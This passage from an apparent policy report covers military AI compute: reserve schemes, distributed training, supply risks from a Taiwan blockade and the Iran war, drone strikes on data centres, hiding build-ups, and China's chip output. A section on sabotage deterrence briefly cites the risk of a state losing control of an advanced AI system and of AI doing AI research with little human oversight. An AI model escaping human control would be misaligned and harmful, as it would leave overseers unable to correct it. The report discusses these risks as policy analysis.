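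### Proposals for a compute reserve

The alternative is to arrange access to other people's machines before a crisis. The US government tried a version of this in 2020, when the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers free time on supercomputers belonging to companies, universities and national laboratories. The experience led to *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. It proposed a permanent organisation that could bring such machines together quickly in a national emergency.

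The reserve has since gained a pilot office, whose members include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. The office wants to agree the rules for access in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them during a disaster. Officials from across the government rehearsed two crisis scenarios in August 2024 (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*), and the office lists a workshop in March 2025. This is slow progress for an idea from 2021. The model also suits scientists with open data better than military commanders with secret data.

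Major Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, argues in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (Carroll 2026) that filling classified data centres with spare chips would leave expensive machines idle between crises and might still not provide enough. She would instead let the military run classified work in commercial data centres during a defined emergency. Software would control who could see the data and remove all traces of it afterwards. She thinks this could cut the time needed to retrain an important model from weeks to days.

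Carroll's main evidence is that Google Cloud already protects sensitive government information with software instead of separate buildings. That information is unclassified, however, and foreign intelligence services would try much harder to get war plans. AI chips can now keep data encrypted except while they are working on it, and can prove to a customer which software they are running. But in October 2025 American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections of this kind with less than $1,000 of equipment. She accepts that software controls can fail and considers the risk worth taking in a fast-moving crisis. That seems reasonable for information that loses its value within days, such as a ship's position, but much less reasonable for the names of agents.

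SCSP's version, the Strategic Compute Reserve, would do more of the work in peacetime. The Pentagon would sign contracts with commercial data centres and have them secured and certified, ready to switch to classified work in a war. This is slower and more expensive to set up than Carroll's plan, but it doesn't rely on software alone.

Renting would be cheap next to building. Suppose the Pentagon took 100,000 H100s for 90 days at an invented price of $3 an hour:

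100,000 × 90 × 24 × $3 = $648 million

This is about 2 per cent of the AI Arsenal request, excluding the cost of preparing the sites and compensating the customers who lose their machines. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), an executive whose company sells AI planning software to the military explains that commands mostly buy such software from their operating budgets. The Iran war had drained those budgets by July. A reserve would need its own fund, or it would compete for money with fuel and training when both cost most.

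### The comparison with reserve airliners

Both Carroll and SCSP take the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as their model. The United States set it up in the early 1950s, after the Berlin airlift had shown how many aircraft a crisis could require. Airlines promise particular aircraft and crews to the Pentagon in return for preference in its peacetime contracts to carry troops and cargo. The military can call up the fleet in three stages, from a regional crisis to full national mobilisation, and the airlines have a day or two to make the aircraft available. The airlines keep operating the planes, and the Pentagon pays for each flight. The military called up part of the fleet for the Gulf War in 1990, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021.

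A compute reserve could copy the contracts, stages and regular exercises, but the incentive to join would be harder to reproduce. Military charters are a useful source of income for an airline, while the Pentagon's AI purchases are tiny compared with the cloud companies' own investment. The Pentagon would probably have to pay a large annual fee, or make membership a condition of something the companies want more, such as quicker permits or sites on federal land.

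An airliner also needs little preparation before it can carry soldiers, and it can return to carrying tourists the next week. A data centre needs new guards, new network connections and official approval before it can handle secret data, and that data must be thoroughly removed before ordinary customers return. Airlines can rebook passengers, but a hospital or bank that runs its services on AI may not find another provider when chips are scarce. Any suitable plane can carry troops, but the military's software won't run on every company's chips.

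### Why classified work can't move at once

The first obstacle is staff. According to Carroll, only US citizens work in the military's classified data centres, while commercial sites may employ foreign nationals. Anyone who can open a rack could copy a disk or attach a device, so a site would have to replace or screen its technicians, cleaners and contractors. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months.

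The building needs approval as well. To handle the most sensitive intelligence, it must meet the standards for a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which cover walls, doors, alarms, and protection against eavesdropping on sound and electronic signals. Security officials then have to authorise each computer system to operate and to connect to a classified network. These steps normally take months, partly because officials test the actual equipment and every later change can require another review. A government could waive some of them in a war, but it would then know less about the risks.

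Data can't move freely either, because secret networks are separate from the internet and anything that crosses between them goes through equipment that checks it. Bringing an unclassified model in is fairly simple, but taking anything out is much harder. A model trained on secret data may reveal secrets, so officials would normally treat its weights as classified. Disks that have held secret files can't simply go back to a commercial customer, and operators often destroy them. The borrowed machines would also need their own switches and storage, because intruders could otherwise get in through other customers' jobs.

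The Pentagon has had this trouble with software alone. Until 2026 Maven depended on Anthropic's Claude, the first advanced language model on classified networks. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it couldn't simply switch to another model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", according to CSIS. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put their technology on classified networks. The agreements widen the choice of models but don't turn any commercial data centre into a classified one.

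Some work could move to commercial sites on the first day, because logistics, translation, software development and defence against hackers all involve a good deal of unclassified data. A commercial site could also do most of a model's training on open data. The military could then copy the model onto its own classified machines, finish the training with secret data and run the model there. This last stage of training usually takes far less compute, so commercial sites would do the largest computing jobs.

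### The case for government-owned machines

A government can use machines it owns without asking anyone's permission. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that AI models improve within months while new compute takes much longer, so a government that waits for each new model will always be behind. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because the machine was already there. Lehane also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. OpenAI would benefit from such spending, because government data centres would need models, but the argument about timing is sound.

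Ownership also protects the military from a supplier that is short of chips or unwilling to help. But it wouldn't have settled the dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, and the government would have to keep replacing its chips as they aged.

Given the Iran figures, it seems sensible for the military to own enough secure compute for its daily work and the first weeks of a war, perhaps tens of thousands of chips, and arrange in advance to borrow the rest. This would cost a fraction of what AI Arsenal would. The main reason to build more would be to train the largest models on classified data from the beginning, and the Pentagon has said little in public about why it needs to do that.

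### Training one model at several sites

The machines a government borrowed would be spread across many sites. Whether they could work together would depend on how often they had to exchange data. Within a data centre, groups of chips often share the work on each layer of a model and exchange results thousands of times a second. Chips far apart can't do this, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

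Between sites, engineers therefore give each one a complete copy of the model and a different part of the training data. After each step, every site has a list of suggested changes, one for each of the model's weights. The sites average their lists, update their copies and start the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, the list is 200 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds and the exchange has to keep up, each site must send

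200 gigabytes ÷ 10 seconds = 20 gigabytes per second, or 160 gigabits per second.

A dedicated fibre link between two large data centres can carry that easily. An ordinary office connection can't.

Sites need less bandwidth if they exchange updates less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for many steps, typically 500 in their experiments, and then shares only the total change in its weights. In the example, this lowers the average to 0.32 gigabits per second. A later version sends the weights in batches and rounds each change to 4 bits, which cuts the traffic by another factor of four. The main disadvantage is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The model can then learn less from the same amount of computing, and this shortfall tends to grow with the number of sites.

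#### A few large sites

Companies already train AI models across a few large, linked sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, at several data centres, using its own chips in groups of 8,960. OpenAI also used more than one data centre to train GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so that a model could be trained across both. These companies controlled every site and could install the same hardware and fast links throughout.

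Google DeepMind showed in April 2026 that much slower links can work. It trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. The system was designed to keep running when some of the hardware failed, which would be useful in a war. But the model was small by 2026 standards, so the test doesn't prove that the method works as well for the largest models.

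Linking the five or ten largest American sites for an emergency project looks feasible, and would provide most of the fourfold or fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling the country's compute. Making different companies' chips work together would probably be harder than overcoming the distance between sites.

#### Thousands of small sites

Pooling thousands of small clusters is much less promising. The largest published attempt appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026, a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

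6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That was an impressive technical result, but it is only about one eight-hundredth of the largest training run known in mid-2025.

It would also take many small sites to match one large one. A thousand clusters with 100 H100s each would have 100,000 chips, less than a tenth of Colossus 2, and someone would have to manage a thousand owners and their equipment. Office computers and gaming cards would help even less with large models. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1.15 terabytes, 36 times what a gaming card with 32 gigabytes can hold.

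Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Producing the attempts takes much of the compute, and each machine can do it alone as long as it receives updated weights from time to time. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect used volunteers' machines to train a model with 32 billion weights this way. An emergency programme could use small clusters to produce attempts and a large site to update the weights.

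#### Running finished models

Dispersed capacity is best used for running models, because one server, or a few side by side, can handle each request, and only the question and answer need to be sent over the network. If a site loses power or comes under attack, as commercial data centres in the Gulf did during the Iran war, other sites can take over its requests. But each site needs its own copy of the model's weights, which gives thieves more places to steal them.

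Small secure sites could meet a large part of military demand. One of the Pentagon's planned 1-megawatt units could power the equivalent of nearly 1,000 H100s. On the cautious assumption used earlier, that is about twice the number needed for the Iran war's peak of 20 billion tokens a day. A government could build, approve and staff a few dozen such units before a crisis, and use the large commercial sites for unclassified work and training.

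## What happens if war cuts off supplies or damages data centres?

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop most deliveries of new AI chips within weeks. Most chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working for years. The main loss would be growth in the world's AI compute, which has recently been more than tripling each year. Hardware failures probably remove less than a tenth of existing compute each year.

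The 2026 Iran war caused both problems on a small scale. It cut off part of Taiwan's gas and helium supplies, and Iranian drones put Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of action for more than half a year.

### What a blockade or invasion would stop

If war cut off exports from Taiwan, the world would lose most of its supply of leading-edge wafers and advanced packaging. It would also lose some memory, because Micron, though American, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan. Server plants in Mexico and Texas would be undamaged, but they would soon have no new chips to install and would run short of boards and power supplies from Taiwanese factories.

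In a blockade the fabs might survive undamaged. A blockade by sea alone would let some finished chips out at first, because they are light enough to send by air. The fabs would then run short of imports, starting with fuel. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and holds about 11 days of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which fuels more than 40 per cent of its power plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas*. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity. The government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting off other users, but hospitals, water pumps and the armed forces would be higher priorities. Chemicals from Japan and spare parts from Europe would run out later.

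An invasion of Taiwan would probably end chip production there. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines. Even if the machines still worked, China would need TSMC's engineers and a steady supply of foreign parts and chemicals, so capturing the fabs wouldn't be enough to keep them producing chips.

### What TSMC's Arizona site can replace

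TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the main backup if chip supplies from Taiwan are lost. Its first fab has been making chips in volume since late 2024 on a 4 nanometre process, part of the 5 nanometre family. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple's figure of more than 100 million chips from the first fab for Apple products in 2026.

The fab also makes AI chips, but they can't yet be finished in Arizona. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the dies for these Blackwell chips were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging.

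The table shows the site as of early December 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes the progress of the third and fourth fabs. The 2028 date for the third fab comes from 周, while TSMC's own target is the end of the decade.

| Arizona plant | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nanometre | operating | since late 2024 |
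| Second fab | 3 nanometre | installing machines | third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nanometre and A16 | machines due from September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | not stated | preparing the site (July) | no date found |
| Fifth fab | not stated | broke ground on 4 December | no date announced |
| TSMC packaging plant | advanced packaging | early construction | no date announced |

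*Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona site will eventually have 12 fabs and packaging plants as part of a $265 billion investment.

If the first fab reaches its planned capacity and makes only AI chips, it could supply about 60 per cent of the advanced wafers that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. TSMC announced the fab in 2020 with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, and those designers used roughly 400,000, according to Epoch AI's figures. The fab would cover a smaller share of today's demand, and it can't make the newest designs, which need 3 nanometre wafers.

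Packaging is the larger gap. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) describes an agreement between Amkor and TSMC to expand advanced packaging in the state. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reports that Nvidia is helping to pay for the expansion with a $1.5 billion advance to Amkor. When Amkor broke ground on its Arizona plant in October 2025, it expected production to begin in early 2028. If Taiwan were cut off before then, dies made in Arizona would have to be packaged by Amkor in South Korea or, after some redesign, by Intel. They would also need Korean memory, which might not be available if the war spread.

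Most of TSMC's production will stay in Taiwan for years. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, says plants outside Taiwan could account for about 20 per cent of the company's capacity by 2028. By 2030, about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below could be in the United States. TSMC now takes four or five quarters to build a fab abroad, down from about six, though installing the machines and starting production takes longer.

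### How a fixed stock of chips behaves

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains one of the few public counts of how often AI chips fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If each interruption had destroyed a different chip, the annual loss would have been

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent.

This probably overstates permanent losses, because operators can repair or restart some of the failed chips. But the failure rate might rise as chips age, and repairs would become harder as spare parts ran out.

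Epoch AI has estimated that the total capacity of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Capacity would keep growing at that rate if deliveries kept pace, but would shrink by 9% a year if they stopped.

| Months after the last delivery | With deliveries | Without deliveries | Growth forgone | Lost to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 98 | 35 | 2 |
| 6 | 182 | 95 | 82 | 5 |
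| 12 | 330 | 91 | 230 | 9 |
| 24 | 1,089 | 83 | 989 | 17 |

After a year, the missed growth in capacity is about 25 times the capacity lost to failures. The 24-month figure is the least realistic, since shortages of chips and power would probably have slowed growth anyway. But even if capacity would only have doubled in the first year, the missed growth would be 11 times the loss from failures.

Better software would make up for part of this. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the 91 units left after a year could do work that would have taken about 257 units at the start. But progress might slow, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

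A country with a large stock when deliveries stopped would therefore keep most of its lead over others that depended on the same suppliers.

Attacks on data centres could remove capacity much faster than ordinary failures do. New Carlisle accounts for 6 per cent of the combined capacity of the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Losing it would remove as much of that capacity as eight months of failures at the rate above.

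### The Iran war's effect on gas and helium

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz early in the war. Taiwan had been getting nearly a third of its LNG from Qatar through the strait. Qatar also usually produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling and for flushing chemicals out of their equipment. Tom's Hardware says helium has no viable substitute in chipmaking and that Taiwan had no strategic stock. Members of Taiwan's chip industry association had supplies for a few weeks but were beginning to see shortages by the third week.

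Taiwan's gas reserve would last only 11 days in a full blockade, but it could cover the shortfall for 33 days if a third of deliveries stopped. The main American strikes lasted five days longer than that, at 38 days, but tankers that had already passed the strait were still arriving in the first weeks, and Taiwan could buy gas elsewhere at a higher price.

The war had no visible effect on TSMC's total output. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so any large loss in March or April should have appeared in the second or third quarter's results. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was a record $46.72 billion, 41 per cent more in dollar terms than a year earlier, according to Observer. Rising prices may have hidden a small loss of wafers, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made more of them without the war.

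The war left lasting damage at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. After the April ceasefire, the Taiwanese association asked the government to store gas and helium, and supported the government's decision to reopen nuclear plants. Taiwan had shut down its last reactor in May 2025.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates the day after the war began. A drone also damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. AWS's first account, in Fortune (2026), described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banking apps and company services in the region went down.

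The sites were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported permanent data losses in both Bahrain and the Emirates. In September AWS still had no date for restoring either region, but it promised an update on Bahrain early in 2027 and one on the Emirates within months.

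AWS divides each region into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. The attack affected all three zones in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes the company as saying it couldn't recover data held only in one of those zones, though it was still working on the other two. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

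An AI company could protect its models in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. It would be much harder to replace the chips, or the capacity to run them, if other data centres were already full.

These were ordinary cloud sites. AI data centres tend to be far more expensive and far larger, and their size makes them easier to hit. An attacker could leave the chips idle without reaching them, by damaging a site's outdoor transformers or cooling equipment. New transformers take so long to arrive that moving the racks to another site might be quicker.

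Drones and missiles launched from Iran can't reach Indiana or Texas, but distance is only partial protection. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in lorries to attack bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. The Gulf states have fewer options. Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground or putting drone defences beside them, but either would add to the cost. OpenAI agreed to be the first tenant at a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but still hasn't signed a lease.

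### China's restrictions on minerals

China can also disrupt chip production without a blockade, because it dominates the supply of several minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It has added restrictions in stages since 2023.

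| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | in force |
| December 2023 | Export licences for more types of graphite | in force |
| September 2024 | Export licences for antimony and some superhard materials | in force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | paused until 27 January 2027 |
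| December 2024 | Ban on exports to US military users | in force |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | in force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | paused until 10 January 2027 |

The materials affect different parts of the supply chain. Gallium goes into power electronics and the lasers in some optical modules, but has little use in logic dies. Chipmakers put small amounts of germanium in advanced transistors, and fibre makers use it in optical cable. Superhard materials, mainly synthetic diamond, cut and thin wafers. Furnaces that grow silicon crystals contain high-purity graphite. Antimony has a minor role in altering silicon's electrical properties.

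Chipmakers need rare earths mostly for their manufacturing equipment. Rare earth magnets help position the wafer in lithography tools, and coatings of yttrium compounds protect the chambers where plasma etches circuits. A shortage would therefore slow new fabs and repairs before it stopped wafers already in production. TSMC has begun early talks with suppliers about equipment that uses fewer rare earth parts, according to a Reuters report that Observer cites.

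China's export rules of October 2025 would be the most serious for AI chips if China enforced them. China would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, wherever the factory was. Its 2024 ban applies directly only to the United States, so Taiwanese and Korean plants can still apply for licences.

Accounts differ on how much China has conceded. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the White House said China would issue general licences that effectively removed the earlier controls (Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025)). Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that the April 2025 restrictions stayed in place. Both can be true, since a general licence makes exporting easier without repealing the rules. China can quickly tighten those rules again, and mines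 and refineries elsewhere will take years to open.

The Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced no lasting settlement on minerals. China had already extended its pause on new rare earth controls until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After the summit, it extended the pause on its ban on critical mineral exports to the United States until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA, in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), that the general licensing rules and the military ban remained. China has also warned of countermeasures against new American limits on its use of AI chips in overseas data centres, so the pauses could end in January.

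### Whether a build-up could be hidden

A government couldn't easily hide a new gigawatt-scale data centre from a rival with satellites. Epoch AI dates the stages of construction by comparing commercial satellite images. It also counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat the site can give off, and so how much power it can use. It checks this estimate against permits and company statements.

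Moving the chips underground wouldn't remove the heat. If a site evaporated water to get rid of 1 gigawatt, it would need

1 billion watts ÷ 2.4 million joules per kilogram ≈ 420 kilograms of water a second,

or about 36,000 tonnes a day. A river or the sea could carry the heat away less visibly, but power lines, substations and construction traffic would still give the site away.

Aerial images have already contradicted an official statement about an AI site. In 2025 Memphis's mayor said xAI was running only 15 of the gas turbines at Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then released thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

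Smaller projects are easier to conceal. A government could put 10 megawatts of chips in each of a hundred warehouses or factories that already use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's database relies partly on American permits, and a secretive state would publish fewer documents. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered only about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide, partly because it began with the largest American sites.

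Foreign governments can also learn little from satellite images about what the machines are doing. If a government took over commercial data centres for one large training run, or replaced old chips with better ones in the same buildings, the sites might look almost unchanged. Yet such a takeover could give the largest project several times as much compute. Other governments would probably learn of such changes from spies or intercepted communications before they saw any sign of them in satellite images.

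### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would not let such a project proceed. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

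They argue that a rival has reason to stop the project before it succeeds, because two possible outcomes threaten the rival's survival. A state with far superior AI might be able to disarm every other state. If it lost control of the system instead, other countries would share the disaster.

The rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each government would hold back from seeking dominance. The three authors think this situation already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some form of inspection.

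RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction works because each side can retaliate after an attack, so neither gains by striking first. MAIM depends on a threat to strike first, which could make a crisis more dangerous if one side wrongly believed the other was close to success. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the comparison concerns how each side restrains the other and that the two cases needn't match in every detail.

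It is also hard to say what would justify an attack. AI improves through many small steps, some of them in software, which satellites can't detect. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to one especially dangerous step, a project in which AI systems do AI research with little human involvement. A state might discover such a project through espionage. A threat can still deter without specifying exactly what would trigger an attack, but this imprecision makes mistakes more likely, particularly if neither side knows how much the other has discovered.

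Sabotage might also do too little damage. The United States has dozens of large AI sites, many companies keep copies of their models in several places, and Amazon's customers in the Gulf mostly recovered by using data centres elsewhere. Destroying five sites the size of New Carlisle would remove about 30 per cent of the capacity Epoch AI tracks. A supporter of MAIM could answer that the largest training runs need a few concentrated sites and that a six-month delay may be enough. That seems plausible for a project with one main site, but less so once developers can train a model across several.

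The most serious difficulty is that governments may not believe a threat to attack their data centres. Iran hit American-owned data centres in countries without nuclear weapons, during a war that had already begun, whereas bombing one in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power's own territory. Covert cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but their effects are uncertain, and a victim that discovered them could improve its defences. Governments may also respond by dispersing, hardening and hiding their data centres, which would make inspection harder.

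MAIM's supporters argue that the alternatives are worse, because an unrestrained race could end with one state dominating the rest or with nobody in control of the technology. That danger is a good reason to want limits that both sides can verify, but it is weaker evidence that threats of sabotage would produce them.

China could also slow an American project without attacking American soil, by cutting off Taiwan. Doing so would risk a wider war and interrupt China's own imports of chips and parts. It would come too late to stop a project that already had its chips.

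## How quickly could China expand its AI computing?

China can build data centres and power stations faster than the United States, but it makes far fewer AI chips. Chinese designers will probably produce the equivalent of 1.3–2 million H100s in 2026, while Nvidia alone ships about 23 million. In an emergency China might raise its output severalfold within about two years, mostly with chips that use ordinary memory and suit only some kinds of AI work. It could lose the compute it rents abroad within days.

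### Estimates of chip output in 2026

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, based on how many chips its memory supplies could support. Epoch AI expects 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower, ordinary memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

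On Epoch AI's figures, either version of the 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, and a 910C about 0.8. The chips that need no foreign memory therefore come to

(750,000 + 240,000) × 0.5 ≈ 500,000 H100-equivalents.

This is the better guide to what Huawei could keep making if it lost its foreign suppliers.

Other estimates of Chinese output vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even 2 million Huawei chips would provide only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei plans to produce up to 1.6 million dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives figures of 1.6 million chips for Huawei, about 1 million for Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 for Cambricon, a specialist AI chip company. Its total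 for all Chinese designers is up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas.

| Source | What it counts | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei chips | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| CFR | Huawei chips, on a generous assumption | 2 million | about 920,000 |
| Gulf News | Huawei dies, upper target | 1.6 million | 400,000–630,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | chips from all Chinese designers | 2.9–3.5 million | 1.3–2.1 million |

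The CFR conversion uses Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. The range for all Chinese designers depends on a guess that the other companies' chips are 50% to 100% as powerful as Huawei's average chip.

Much of the disagreement about Huawei's output comes from how it is counted. Each Ascend chip contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies make 800,000 chips. The same number appears as chips in one report and as dies in another, and confusing the two doubles or halves the estimate of Huawei's output. Huawei's target also includes dies it already had in stock and relies on the company's own forecasts of yield, the share of dies that work.

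3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites JP Morgan analysts' estimate that a wafer takes about six months to process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and that packaging and assembly take another two. A wafer started after April therefore adds no finished chips that year, although it may be included in an estimate based on wafers. Targets also tend to be higher than analysts' estimates. Cambricon was reportedly aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, while JP Morgan expected 300,000–350,000.

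Epoch AI's total for Huawei matches the expected shipments reported by the Wall Street Journal. The two figures aren't fully independent, though, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PR chips, comes from another press report.

Official statistics provide a rough check on the estimates above. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives China's AI computing capacity as 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ*, a Bulgarian report on an industry conference, gives 2,592 exaflops for the end of September 2026. If both count 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, China added about 1 million H100-equivalents in nine months, including imported chips. That fits the estimates, though the two figures come from different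 bodies that may count differently.

### Wafers, yield and lithography

SMIC has to make advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. It uses older machines whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long. To print fine enough patterns, it exposes some layers several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This takes longer and makes faults more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

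Faults hurt large dies most. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 per cent of them work. With the same density of faults, the yield for larger dies would be

0.70^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35 per cent for a 400 mm² die in the Ascend 950

0.70^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18 per cent for a 665 mm² die in the Ascend 910C.

This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. A wafer holds about 140 of them, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each.

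SMIC seems to have enough wafers for the number of AI chips it can finish. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 43,000 wafers, or 6 per cent of a year's production at the 2026 rate. If yields were half as good, the chips would need 12 per cent. But phone chips and other AI designs use the same production lines, and TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) expected competition for those lines to limit Cambricon's growth.

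China is trying to make its own lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to overcome SMIC's limits until after 2030.

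A laboratory EUV machine only has to show that the method works, but one in a fab has to print more than a hundred wafers an hour for months, align each layer to within a few nanometres and rarely break down. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV didn't appear until 2019. China may need less time because it is copying a proven method. Still, nothing published suggests that Chinese EUV machines could add to chip output in an emergency this decade.

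Chinese versions of the older machines could be useful sooner. In 2025, SMIC began testing one designed for 28-nanometre chips, according to the Financial Times. With repeated exposures, the machine might eventually make more advanced chips. It would also give SMIC some protection if foreign suppliers stopped sending spare parts.

Chinese fabs still depend on equipment from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The machines need regular parts, software and visits from engineers. When the US tightened its export rules in October 2022, American suppliers quickly pulled staff out of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. If all foreign support stopped, SMIC's yields would probably fall first, and machines would then go out of service one by one as parts wore out.

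### Memory and packaging

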